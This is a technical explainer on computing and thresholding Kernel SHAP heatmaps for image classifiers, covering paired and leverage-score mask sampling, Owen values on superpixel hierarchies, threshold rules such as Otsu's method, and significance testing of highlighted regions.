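$$\text{consistency}=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\bigl(\hat\phi^{(a)},\hat\phi^{(b)}\bigr)$$

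Five runs give ten pairs to compare. Hwang and colleagues found on tabular data that confident predictions could still have inconsistent explanations, so a classifier's confidence can't replace this check.

The number of masks needed for a steady ranking depends partly on the fill. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares three versions of LIME by making ten heatmaps for each of 100 photographs, with the same superpixels but different masks. It measures how well the ten rankings of the top ten superpixels agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard LIME scored 0.889, and two versions that inpaint the hidden regions scored 0.852 and 0.723. Agarwal and Nguyen, however, had mostly found that inpainting made LIME steadier.

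High consistency shows only that the mask noise is small. With more masks, Kernel SHAP converges on the Shapley values for the chosen fill, but this doesn't correct any problems with the fill itself. With a black fill, the empty space in a digit would still score zero however many masks were used.

Repeated runs with each fill can show whether heatmaps differ because of the fill or because there are too few masks. If two heatmaps made with a black fill differ as much as a black-fill heatmap and a white-fill one, there are too few masks to measure the effect of the fill. If heatmaps made with the same fill are similar but the black-fill and white-fill ones differ, more masks won't remove the difference.

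## Which masks to draw, and whether to score pixels or regions

Halving the noise in a heatmap just by drawing more masks takes four times as many. Choosing the masks better can reduce the noise without extra model runs and without changing the true Shapley values. Scoring a few dozen regions instead of thousands of pixels saves far more model runs, but it changes those values.

### Drawing each mask with its opposite

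In paired sampling, the software runs the model on a random mask and then on its complement, which shows exactly the players that the mask hides. The complement doesn't help to separate the scores, but it can remove noise. Subtracting one additive prediction from the other and using the fixed total gives

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\;\approx\;\tfrac12\bigl[v(N)-v(\varnothing)+v(S)-v(\bar S)\bigr]$$

Only the difference between the two outputs appears here, so anything that raises both by the same amount cancels.

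*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* and *ShapleyOG* (2026) explain the cancellation by splitting v into two parts. The even part, ½[v(S) + v(S̄)], is the same for a mask and its complement, while the odd part, ½[v(S) − v(S̄)], changes sign. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, but the even part adds noise to the regression unless each mask is paired with its complement.

In the dog photograph, one pair of masks shows the head alone (output 0.4) and the body with the grass (0.3). The total to divide is 0.8, so the head's score is ½(0.8 + 0.4 − 0.3) = 0.45. A second pair shows the body alone (0.3) and the head with the grass (0.5). This gives the body 0.30 and leaves 0.05 for the grass. The exact values are 0.467, 0.317 and 0.017, so the largest error from these four runs is 0.033. The three single-region masks gave an error of up to 0.083.

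The remaining error comes from the three-way interaction. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if no interaction involves more than two players, paired Kernel SHAP is exact once it has M − 1 pairs that separate the players. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends this to all games by proving that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a regression that also fits every pairwise interaction to the same masks. With 50 superpixels, that regression has 1,275 coefficients and needs at least about as many masks, while paired Kernel SHAP has only 50 coefficients.

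In Covert and Lee's tests on tabular data, pairing cut the number of masks needed by a factor of about nine on average. In the later experiment with photographs divided into 196 patches, it cut the number by a factor of about three.

### When pairs add noise

Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that, once n is large, sampling n pairs never gives a higher variance than sampling n single masks. But n pairs take twice as many model runs, so the proof doesn't show which is better for the same number of runs.

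Their variance formulas show when pairing helps. With the same number of runs, pairing each mask with its complement lowers the variance if v(S) tends to differ from the additive prediction in the same direction for both masks. If the differences are always in opposite directions, pairing doubles the variance.

Pairing each mask with its complement usually helps when a classifier recognises a dog from either its head or its body. If a mask shows the head and its complement shows the body, both outputs are higher than the additive prediction, and the two errors cancel. The errors add up instead for the artificial classifier in the previous section, which outputs 0.9 once half the players are visible and 0 before that. If a mask shows 60 percent of the players, its output is 0.36 too high, and its complement's is 0.36 too low. Pairing would raise the standard error by about 41 percent for this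 classifier.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, derive a similar condition for the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, where pairing always helps if the model's output never changes sign. Probabilities meet this condition, but logits may not. In their experiments, pairing sometimes increased the error when outputs took both signs. The models were ensembles of ten decision trees, so the size of the effect could differ for an image network.

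With paired Kernel SHAP, noise from one part of an image can also affect the estimate for another part that it doesn't interact with. Mayer and Wüthrich compared paired Kernel SHAP with a method that reveals the players one by one in a random order and then in the reverse order. In a game with five players, the first two interacted only with each other. The ordering method gave the first player's exact value, −0.8153, from a single order and its reverse. Kernel SHAP estimated −0.8593 from 100 random samples.

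In a ten-player game, the ordering method had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP for the same number of samples, but each of its samples took 20 runs instead of two, and Kernel SHAP had smaller errors for the same number of runs.

### Drawing every mask size equally often

With 50 superpixels, about 23 percent of masks drawn from the Shapley kernel show or hide exactly one superpixel. Only 100 such masks exist, so 2,148 independent draws would include each about five times. With a fixed fill, a repeated mask gives the same output, so running the model on it again is wasted computation. When the budget allows, shap avoids this by listing every mask of these sizes once.

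*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) draws masks in proportion to their leverage scores. A mask's leverage score measures how strongly the model's output for that mask can pull the fitted regression towards it. For Kernel SHAP, this score is 1 divided by the number of masks of the same size, so every size is equally likely to be drawn.

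The regression must correct for the changed draw by giving a mask with k visible players a weight proportional to 1/(k(M − k)). With 50 superpixels, a mask that shows one region gets about 13 times the weight of one that shows 25. Only 4 percent of the draws now show or hide a single region, while about half show between 13 and 37 regions, compared with a quarter when masks are drawn from the kernel.

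Fumagalli and colleagues restate the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted scores' squared error, weighted by the kernel and summed over all possible masks, is at most 1 + ε times the lowest error that any additive scores could achieve. The number of masks needed is of the order of

$$M\log\frac{M}{\delta}+\frac{M}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

The guarantee holds with or without pairs. It concerns the fit, but it also limits the error of the scores, because the best-fitting scores are the Shapley values and any departure from them worsens the fit by a known amount. In the notation of the earlier sections, with σ² for the average squared miss under the kernel,

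$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\;\le\;\varepsilon\,c\,\sigma^2$$

For 50 superpixels, c is about 9. If a typical miss is 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.013 per region when spread evenly. The guarantee leaves out a constant factor, so a user can't work out from it whether reaching that accuracy takes 1,000 masks or 20,000.

Li and colleagues give bounds with the constants included, again for the unbiased version. They also analyse a rule between the two, which draws size k with probability proportional to 1/√(k(M − k)), and prove that it gives the smallest bound within their framework. For outputs between 0 and 1, the table lists how many masks guarantee a 95 percent probability that the square root of the summed squared errors is below 0.1.

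| How the software draws masks | 50 superpixels | 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| By the Shapley kernel | 577,000 | 15.4 million |
| Every size equally often | 5.2 million | 139 million |
| In-between rule | 549,000 | 10.7 million |

These are upper bounds for the worst-case model, so they don't show which rule works best on an ordinary photograph. Leverage sampling has the largest bound here, yet it did better than the kernel in practice. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, treat it as the best earlier method after tests on eight datasets. Their own estimator's error was up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than leverage sampling's.

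### Fitting interactions as well

A more flexible function can follow the model's outputs more closely, which leaves smaller misses and so less noise. Fumagalli and colleagues add a coefficient for each chosen group of players, which counts only when the whole group is visible. After the fit, they divide each group's coefficient equally among its members:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i+\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

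Here β stands for the fitted coefficients, and T runs over the groups that contain player i. With all the masks, this gives the exact Shapley values, whichever groups the user includes.

Since pairing already accounts for pairwise interactions, the larger regression helps only if it includes groups of three. It then has 20,875 coefficients for 50 superpixels and about 1.26 million for 196 patches, and a unique fit needs roughly that many masks or more. The user can include only some of the groups of three, but in tests with 60 or more players this brought only modest gains.

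The image tests used 9 to 16 regions, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values for comparison. The models were a ResNet-18 and several vision transformers, and each test used a fixed fill and 30 examples. For the transformer with a three-by-three grid, adding triples to paired masks lowered the mean squared error from 0.000033 to 0.000027. The median squared error rose from 0.000011 to 0.000018, so the typical photograph may not have benefited. For a house-price model with eight features, the mean error fell more than a hundredfold. The difference may come from interactions among more than three patches, which the regression can't fit even with triples.

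Witter and colleagues correct the misses differently. They fit a simple function to the sampled outputs, compute its Shapley values exactly, and then add an estimate of the Shapley values of the difference between the model's outputs and the function's. The function can be a set of decision trees, whose Shapley values can be computed quickly and exactly. The tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP with few masks, but could be far more accurate with more. If the function is additive and both steps use the same masks, the correction is zero and the result is identical to that of leverage sampling.

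In tests that included images, Fumagalli and colleagues found that only the tree version performed about as well as their own method. The tree version had an advantage on their tabular data, where the models being explained were also tree-based.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that, although these estimators have different formulas, the main part of their error depends only on how the software draws the masks and which simpler function stands in for the model. Their method uses a first batch of masks to decide how to draw the rest. After drawing them, it chooses the simpler function that gives the smallest estimated error.

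### Cutting an object in two

Scoring every pixel of a 224-by-224 photograph takes at least 50,175 masks, while scoring 50 superpixels takes at least 49. No improvement in sampling reduces the number of masks by nearly as much. But a region's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of the values its pixels would get as separate players, and it can depend on where the region's boundaries are drawn.

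Suppose a photograph shows a bird and its nest. One model outputs 1 if the whole bird and the nest are both visible, and 0 otherwise. Another outputs 1 if the whole bird, the nest or both are visible, and 0 otherwise. For both models, showing only part of the bird has the same effect as hiding all of it. If the bird is a single region and the nest is another, Kernel SHAP gives each region a score of 0.5 for either model.

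If a region boundary cuts the bird in half, the first model needs all three regions, so each gets a third of the credit and the bird's total rises to 0.667. In the second model, the bird gets the credit only if both halves appear before the nest, which happens in a third of the orders, so its total falls to 0.333. The photograph, models and fill are unchanged, and there is no sampling noise.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977, can undo this change. It is like the Shapley value, but it averages only over orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. If the two halves of the bird form a group, the nest can no longer come between them, and the bird's total returns to 0.5. If the grouping wrongly puts one half with the nest, the bird's total moves further from 0.5 than it did without groups.

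| Treatment of the bird | Total for the bird, model needs both | Total for the bird, model needs either |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two regions, Shapley value | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Two regions grouped together, Owen value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One half grouped with the nest, Owen value | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Owen's name also refers to a formula that writes the ordinary Shapley value as an integral. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn against confusing this formula with the group-based Owen value. A program that offers "Owen sampling" may be using the integral, which involves no groups.

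### Squares, superpixels and trees

Square patches are easy to reproduce and suit vision transformers, which already divide the image into squares. But they don't follow the content of the photograph, so if a patch contains part of a wing and some sky, the heatmap colours both alike. Superpixels follow edges better, but they group pixels by colour, so a black and white bird may be split into several pieces. In both cases the user chooses the regions before the first model run and can't refine them afterwards.

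A hierarchy avoids the fixed choice by arranging the image as a tree, with the whole photograph at the top, two regions below it, two parts of each below those, and so on down to single pixels. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the formula for the Owen value on such a tree. To score a region, the calculation averages the region's effect when its sibling is fully visible and when its sibling is fully hidden. It does the same at every level above. If a region isn't split further, the change in output is divided equally among its pixels.

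A balanced tree with d levels of splits needs on the order of 4^d model runs. Four levels give 16 regions for about 256 runs, whereas exact Shapley values for 16 regions take 65,536. Eight levels would take about 65,000 runs, so practical versions split only the region with the largest total score, and repeat until they reach the limit on model runs. This works well for a compact object, but a region whose positive and negative parts cancel may never be split.

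The final division by area also changes how the map looks. If two regions both score 0.3 and one has 200 pixels while the other has 2,000, each pixel in the smaller region gets ten times as much. Superpixel maps usually colour a whole region by its total, which would make the two look equally important.

Shap's partition method halves each rectangle along its longer side. The cuts pay no attention to the picture, so it may take many splits to isolate an object. ShapBPT builds its tree from the bottom up. Each pixel starts as a region, and the software repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

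$$\text{(squared colour range)}\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

measured on the merged region. None of the merging requires running the classifier. The explanation then works down the tree, and its first few cuts tend to follow outlines in the photograph.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* uses the classifier to decide which regions to merge. It starts with regions enclosed by detected edges, shows the classifier each region alone, and merges neighbours that produce similar outputs. The aim is a hierarchy in which any region that contains a recognisable part is also recognisable.

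The proof that this works assumes that a merged region's output is the average of its parts' outputs. This assumption fails for the bird, whose halves affect the output only when both are present. Each half produces 0 alone, as does the sky, so testing regions one at a time gives no basis for joining the halves to each other before joining one of them to the sky.

### What the comparisons found

Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments, each on 274 to 621 images, with classifiers, an object detector and other image models. They compared their colour-based trees with shap's rectangles and with LIME on superpixels, using 100, 500 or 1,000 model runs per image. They measured overlap with the object's outline and the change in output when the top-ranked pixels were added or removed. The trees did better than the rectangles throughout, and with only 100 runs they beat most of the other methods.

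Overlap favours a method that follows outlines, even if the classifier relies on the background. One of the seven experiments avoids this problem by using an artificial model that outputs the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct map is exactly the object. A good result there shows that the tree finds an outline quickly when the outline is the right answer. The comparison with LIME is harder to interpret because LIME always had one superpixel for every five runs. A larger budget therefore gave it more regions but no more masks per region.

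In a separate study, 20 people each ranked four kinds of map for four photographs by how well the maps helped them understand the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51 percent of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM (a method that uses the network's gradients) in 33 percent, LIME in 10 percent and shap's rectangles in 6 percent. The participants could not know which pixels the network used, so the rankings measure only how clear people find the maps.

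O-Shap's results are more mixed. Its paper compares it with SHAP and with h-SHAP, which uses a fixed hierarchy of rectangles, using a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs.

| | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Agreement with the bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per photograph | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap matched outlines best of the three but bounding boxes worst. With the smaller ResNet-18, it took 2.36 seconds, against 2.00 for SHAP. The paper attributes SHAP's computing time to exponential growth with the number of pixels, but its timings rise only from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds as the number of pixels grows 64-fold. The SHAP maps must therefore be sampled estimates, and some of their scatter may be noise that more masks would remove.

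With a fixed fill, the tree methods use no random masks, so a second run gives an identical heatmap and can't reveal a badly placed boundary. A larger budget splits the regions further, so maps made with 100 and 1,000 model runs differ in both their players and their level of detail. Moving a square grid by half a patch, or changing the number of superpixels, is a more useful check. If the bird's total score changes a lot between two such maps, and both used enough masks, the boundaries are the likely cause.

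## How the threshold decides what is highlighted

Once the fill, players and masks are chosen, Kernel SHAP gives every player a score. Readers usually just want to know which part of the image mattered, which requires separating the highlighted pixels from the rest. Studies that compare a heatmap with a doctor's outline of a tumour use an explicit threshold. Elsewhere, the colour scale often separates them by making some pixels vivid and others too faint to notice.

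### One grid, nine rules

Suppose a photograph is divided into 16 squares and Kernel SHAP has scored each one. The scores add up to 0.80, and each has a standard error of 0.02 because the masks are chosen at random.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Row 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Row 3 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
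| Row 4 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Depending on the rule, the highlighted area covers anything from one square to twelve.

| Rule | Squares | Scores of the highlighted squares |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scores only | 12 | everything above 0 |
| More than two standard errors above zero | 7 | 0.30, 0.16, 0.14, 0.11, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Otsu's method, absolute values | 5 | 0.30, 0.16, 0.14, −0.12, 0.11 |
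| Otsu's method, signed scores | 4 | 0.30, 0.16, 0.14, 0.11 |
| Top 25 percent | 4 | 0.30, 0.16, 0.14, 0.11 |
| Top 25 percent by absolute value | 4 | 0.30, 0.16, 0.14, −0.12 |
| Halfway from lowest score to highest | 4 | 0.30, 0.16, 0.14, 0.11 |
| At least half the maximum | 2 | 0.30, 0.16 |
| Top level of a three-level Otsu cut | 1 | 0.30 |

Keeping every positive score highlights too much to be useful. *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* compared a classifier's saliency maps with recordings of where doctors looked. The saliency maps typically had many more positive pixels than the doctors' maps, which can make such a comparison unreliable.

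Absolute values mix evidence for the class with evidence against it. The square with −0.12 lowered the output, but it would look the same as the others if all highlighted squares had the same colour. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) used absolute SHAP values in this way to measure overlap with pathologists' outlines.

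A threshold of 0.5 can mean half the highest score or the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores. On the grid, the first is 0.15 and the second is 0.09. *More than just a heatmap*, a study of medical scans, uses the second meaning, because it rescales each map so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. On the rescaled map, a threshold of 0.3 highlights twelve squares and one of 0.7 highlights a single square. Both meanings depend heavily on the highest score. If it doubled to 0.60 and the other 15 scores stayed the same, either threshold of 0.5 would highlight only that square.

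### Automatic cuts

Otsu's method tries every possible cut t and picks the one that best separates the scores into two groups. It maximises

$$w_1(t)\,w_2(t)\,\bigl[\mu_1(t)-\mu_2(t)\bigr]^2$$

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of pixels above and below the cut, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their average scores. This is equivalent to making the scores within each group as similar as possible. *Noise-robust detection and tracking of salt domes in postmigrated volumes* (2018), which uses the method on seismic images, notes that it assumes a histogram with two peaks. Heatmaps often have one large peak near zero and a long tail, so the best cut may not be a natural boundary.

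The method is popular in medical imaging because it adapts to each map. *SHAMSUL* (2023) used it on SHAP and LIME maps of chest X-rays, with a separate threshold for each disease. *Saliency Map and Deep Learning in Binary Classification of Brain Tumours* used it because a single fixed threshold would not work for different networks.

A map can also have three levels. *Segment What It Can Draw* (2026) found that patches next to a skin lesion can get intermediate scores, so a two-level cut may merge a small lesion with its surroundings. To address this, the paper uses a three-level version of Otsu's method, which sets two thresholds. The software keeps only the top level if the gap between the thresholds is large compared with the spread of the scores, and otherwise uses the two-level cut. On the grid, keeping only the top level highlights one square and the two-level cut highlights four, so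 the user still has to choose how large the gap must be.

Another approach is to look for a range of thresholds that give similar results. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) lowers the threshold in up to 64 steps and counts the highlighted regions at each one. The count is steady at first and then fluctuates, and the method takes the lowest threshold in the steady range. The paper uses maps of manufacturing defects, but it is easy to count the regions in a SHAP heatmap the same way. If the count changes at almost every step, there is little reason to prefer one threshold to the next.

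### The colour scale

A colour scale can hide differences without removing any pixels. Clipping at percentiles, as the same defect paper does, gives each score R a colour strength of

$$C=\min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \frac{R-P_{\text{low}}}{P_{\text{high}}-P_{\text{low}}}\right\}\right\}$$

where P_low and P_high are the scores at the two chosen percentiles. Suppose the scale for the grid starts at zero and ends at the 90th percentile, which is 0.15. The squares with 0.30 and 0.16 both get full colour, and the square with 0.14 gets 93 percent. Without clipping, 0.16 would get 53 percent and 0.14 would get 47, and the strongest square would clearly stand out. Clipping is useful when one extreme pixel would otherwise make the rest of the map invisible, but the reader needs to know where the scale ends.

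Stretching each map to its own minimum and maximum makes a map whose highest score is 0.003 look as vivid as one whose highest score is 0.30. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) shows the same maps on separate scales and on a common one, where some are visibly dimmer. A common scale is better for comparing heatmaps made with two fills, because otherwise a fill that produced almost no signal may seem to have produced a strong one.

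### Highlights in pure noise

A rule that highlights the top 1 percent of pixels marks 502 pixels on a 224-by-224 image, even if all 50,176 scores are random noise. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a threshold at half the maximum marks roughly 850 pixels, and Otsu's method marks about half the image. All three rules set the threshold from the scores themselves, so they can't return an empty map for noise.

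A cut at a multiple of the standard error can return an empty map, but it is subject to the multiple testing problem. If all 784 pixels of a digit image are irrelevant, a test at the 5 percent level still marks about 39 of them, half in red and half in blue. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of pixels, which keeps the chance of even one false highlight below 5 percent. For a digit, this raises the cut from two standard errors to about four. In the artificial example with shap's default number of masks, the standard error was 0.016, so the cut would be 0.064, which is more than 50 times the average pixel score and would miss most real effects.

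On the grid, the correction raises the threshold to about three standard errors. The two squares with values of 0.05 fall below it, and the square with 0.06 is just above it.

Choosing the highest scores also exaggerates them. Suppose a digit's 784 scores are pure noise with a standard error of 0.016. The top 1 percent, eight pixels, will average about 0.043, but with new masks the same eight pixels will average about zero. Significance tests on a highlighted region have to allow for this kind of selection. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) describes a test that compares the average image value of the pixels above a saliency threshold with that of the remaining pixels. An ordinary test would overstate the significance of the difference because the image itself determined the region.

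*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) found that an ordinary p-value stayed small even for an image with no tumour, while a corrected one could be used to tell real detections from false ones. The experiments used CAM, which relies on the network's internal activations, and the tests concern the image's pixel values rather than errors in the scores. A simpler safeguard against mask noise in Kernel SHAP is to choose the region with one set of masks and estimate its total score with another.

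### Squares that change sides

Squares with scores near the cut can cross it when the software draws new masks. Suppose the grid shows the true scores and each run adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Under the half-maximum rule, the square with 0.16 will be highlighted in about two-thirds of runs and the square with 0.14 in about a third. The cut also varies between runs, because the maximum has its own error. The set of the top four squares is more stable and changes in only about one run in 15, because the fourth-highest score is 0.11 and the fifth is 0.06.

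Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether such a selection is reliable. One test goes down the ranking from the top and stops at the first rank it can't confirm. Another checks whether the top K features are the right ones, regardless of their order. It compares every feature in the set with every feature outside it, and the set passes only if all the differences are significant. For the top 50 pixels of a digit, that means 36,700 comparisons, and one pair with close importance scores on either side of the cutoff is enough to make the set fail.

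The tests were run on neural networks for five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features, using 30 inputs from each dataset and 50 runs per input. Their error rates stayed within the guaranteed limits. But on German credit data, at the 5 percent level, the tests failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs, and the typical input had one confirmed rank. An image has far more features, often with far smaller scores, so its pixel ranking is likely to be even less reliable.

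Goldwasser and Hooker also let Kernel SHAP keep sampling until the test passed, and made the test stricter to allow for the repeated checking. At the 10 percent level, this confirmed the set of the top five features for every input in all five datasets, but it failed to confirm their exact order for at least one input in each dataset. Highlighting requires only the set.

They also estimate how many samples it takes to separate two close scores:

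$$n'=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\bigl(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2\bigr)$$

Here σ̃ is the standard deviation of a single sample, and z is 1.96 for the 5 percent level. The formula is for an estimator that samples each player separately, but mask noise in Kernel SHAP also falls with the square root of the sample size. On the grid, separating scores of 0.11 and 0.06 takes about 1.2 times as many masks as the original run, and separating 0.16 and 0.14 takes nearly eight times as many. Moving the cut to a gap in the scores can therefore save a lot of computation.

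In *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) found in their experiments that an estimator that is good at finding the top players is not always the best at estimating every score. They recommend spending most of the model runs on players near the border between the top players and the rest. Their method also uses the same random mask to measure different players' effects, because an error that raises two scores equally does not change which is higher.

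A selected set of squares can be graded in three ways. Suppose a run picks the squares with 0.30 and 0.14 as the top two, when the correct pair is 0.30 and 0.16. An all-or-nothing grade is 0, the share of correct squares is one half, and the difference in score between the missed square and the one picked instead is 0.02. The third measure is often the most sensible for a heatmap, since swapping two nearly equal squares hardly matters.

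### Thresholds in medical imaging

Medical studies often measure how well the highlighted area matches an expert's outline by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The threshold can change which explanation method scores highest. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) tested seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions. The table shows the average overlap for five of them at three thresholds on the rescaled map. XRAI scores whole regions, and SmoothGrad IG averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image.

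| Method | Cut at 0.3 | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME rises from fourth place to first as the threshold changes, although its maps stay the same. Aksoy attributes LIME's constant overlap to its use of superpixels. But superpixels with graded scores would also drop out one by one as the threshold rises, so the LIME maps had probably been reduced to on/off masks beforehand. Kernel SHAP was not tested, though a superpixel map from it would change with the threshold.

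Aksoy proposes averaging the overlap over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, which ranks XRAI first and LIME second. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it gives extreme thresholds as much weight as sensible ones, and someone looking at a single heatmap still has to choose one threshold.

Other studies found that the ranking of methods was more stable across thresholds. Costa da Silva compared LIME, SHAP's DeepExplainer and two versions of Grad-CAM on 2,847 images of lymph-node tissue. The ranking was the same with Otsu's method and with fixed thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. *More than just a heatmap* also reports a consistent ranking across several thresholds. These results are reassuring for comparing methods, but they are averages, so the pixels highlighted in any one image may still have changed a lot.

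A fixed percentage also suits some images much better than others. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) searched for the percentile threshold whose highlighted area best matched each brain tumour's outline. The result ranged from 71 to 96, so the best highlighted area ranged from 4 to 29 percent of the scan. If a rule always highlights 10 percent, even a perfect ranking can't score an overlap above 0.40 for a tumour that covers 4 percent, or above 0.34 for one that covers 29 percent. Nobody can tune the threshold this way for a new patient, because doing so requires the correct outline.

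### High scores can repeat each other

Even with exact scores and a stable ranking, the highest-scoring pixels may not be the most informative group. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) illustrates this with a game that adds up numbers but counts each distinct number only once. For example, three tiles showing 3, 3 and 1 have a total of 4. The two 3s share the credit for one 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5, while the 1 has a value of 1. The two highest-scoring tiles are therefore the 3s, which together give only 3, whereas a 3 and the 1 give 4.

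Photographs contain similar repetition. Two patches of a duck's head may both have high scores, although the second adds little once the first is visible. Sumiyasu and colleagues instead add patches one at a time, each time choosing the patch b that raises the output most given the set S already visible:

$$v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)=\bigl[v(\{b\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+I(S,b)$$

The bracketed term is what patch b adds on its own. I(S, b) is the interaction between b and the visible patches S, and it is negative when b repeats information already in those patches.

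The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly, each divided into 196 patches. The transformer recognised 90 percent of the photographs from about eight patches (4 percent) selected by the new method, and 25 percent from the same number selected by Shapley value. The new method's patches often included some background, such as the sea around a duck.

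Part of this gap may be noise, because the Shapley values came from only 200 random samples. The test also favours the new method, which chooses patches using the same output that the test measures. Still, the three tiles show that better sampling would not remove the problem. Finding eight patches takes about 1,540 model runs, fewer than shap's default for 196 players.

The patches that best support a classification when revealed are not always the ones that best disrupt it when hidden, so a single highlighted area can't always represent both. When Sumiyasu and colleagues removed patches until the classification failed, their method selected mostly the object and little of the background.

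*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) treats highlighting as a division of seats in a parliament. If three regions jointly earn two seats and two other regions jointly earn one, the Shapley values are 0.67 for each of the first three and 0.5 for each of the other two. Highlighting the top three regions therefore gives all three seats to the first group, although it earned only two. The paper's method selects the region with the highest score, lowers the scores of the remaining regions, mostly those that have a joint effect with it, and repeats.

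They tried it on a photograph of a brown bear, using 247 regions and 50,000 samples, and selected ten regions. Seven of the ordinary top ten were on the bear's shoulders. The new selection was more spread out. Its total score was 27 percent lower, and its "synergy", their measure of joint effects between the selected regions, was 67 percent lower. In a follow-up with 100 photographs and 5,000 samples each, the score was on average 27 percent lower and the synergy 89 percent lower. The computation took about an hour per 1,000 samples.

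This kind of diversity differs from removing repetition. If a classifier needs both the head and the body to recognise a dog, the two have a positive joint effect, so selecting the head lowers the body's score, whereas Sumiyasu and colleagues' method would raise the body's priority. Czarnecki and colleagues did not report whether the classifier still recognised the bear from the ten selected regions, so their selection is better understood as a representative sample of the heatmap than as the evidence the classifier needs.

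### Cuts on the model's confidence

Instead of cutting the scores, the user can look for a minimal set S that keeps the model's output high when only its pixels remain:

$$v(S)\ge\tau$$

where τ is the minimum confidence. The dog photograph from the first section shows how much the choice of τ matters. The model's output for the full image was 0.9.

| Minimum output for "dog" | Smallest sets that reach it |
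|---|---|
| 0.09 | the empty set, because the fill alone gives 0.1 |
| 0.25 | the head alone, or the body alone |
| 0.45 | the head and body, or the head and grass |
| 0.80 | the head and body |

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) criticise an earlier method, SAG, for allowing low thresholds of this kind. SAG sets τ as a fraction of the model's confidence in the full image, and if the fraction is low enough, any combination of patches counts as sufficient. Even a moderate fraction can make τ too low if the model is unsure about the full image. If its confidence is 0.2, half of that is 0.1, and another class may well have a higher output.

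Kelly and colleagues use ReX, the causal method discussed earlier, which requires the original class to remain the top one. Across 15 classifiers, the average set covered between 5 and 25 percent of the image. ReX's rule excludes SAG's weakest cases, but it doesn't require much confidence either. With 1,000 classes, a class can come first with a very low probability. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sets have very low confidence, but leave open how low is too low.

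A high confidence threshold doesn't guarantee that the highlighted pixels will look meaningful to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for sets of pixels sufficient for 99 percent confidence on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These sets averaged less than 5 percent of the pixels and looked like nonsense to people. New networks trained only on such 5 percent subsets were about as accurate on matching test subsets as ordinary networks were on full images, so the scattered pixels did contain usable patterns. But a sufficient set is specific to one network, since subsets that one network classified with 95 percent accuracy were classified with only 26 percent accuracy by another network of the same design.

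*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) avoids an explicit threshold by training a mask for each image. The training keeps the network's output close to the original, while a penalty keeps the visible area small. The resulting masks are almost binary, so they need little thresholding. The user instead has to choose the strength of the penalty, which controls how much of the image stays visible.

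### What an unhighlighted pixel means

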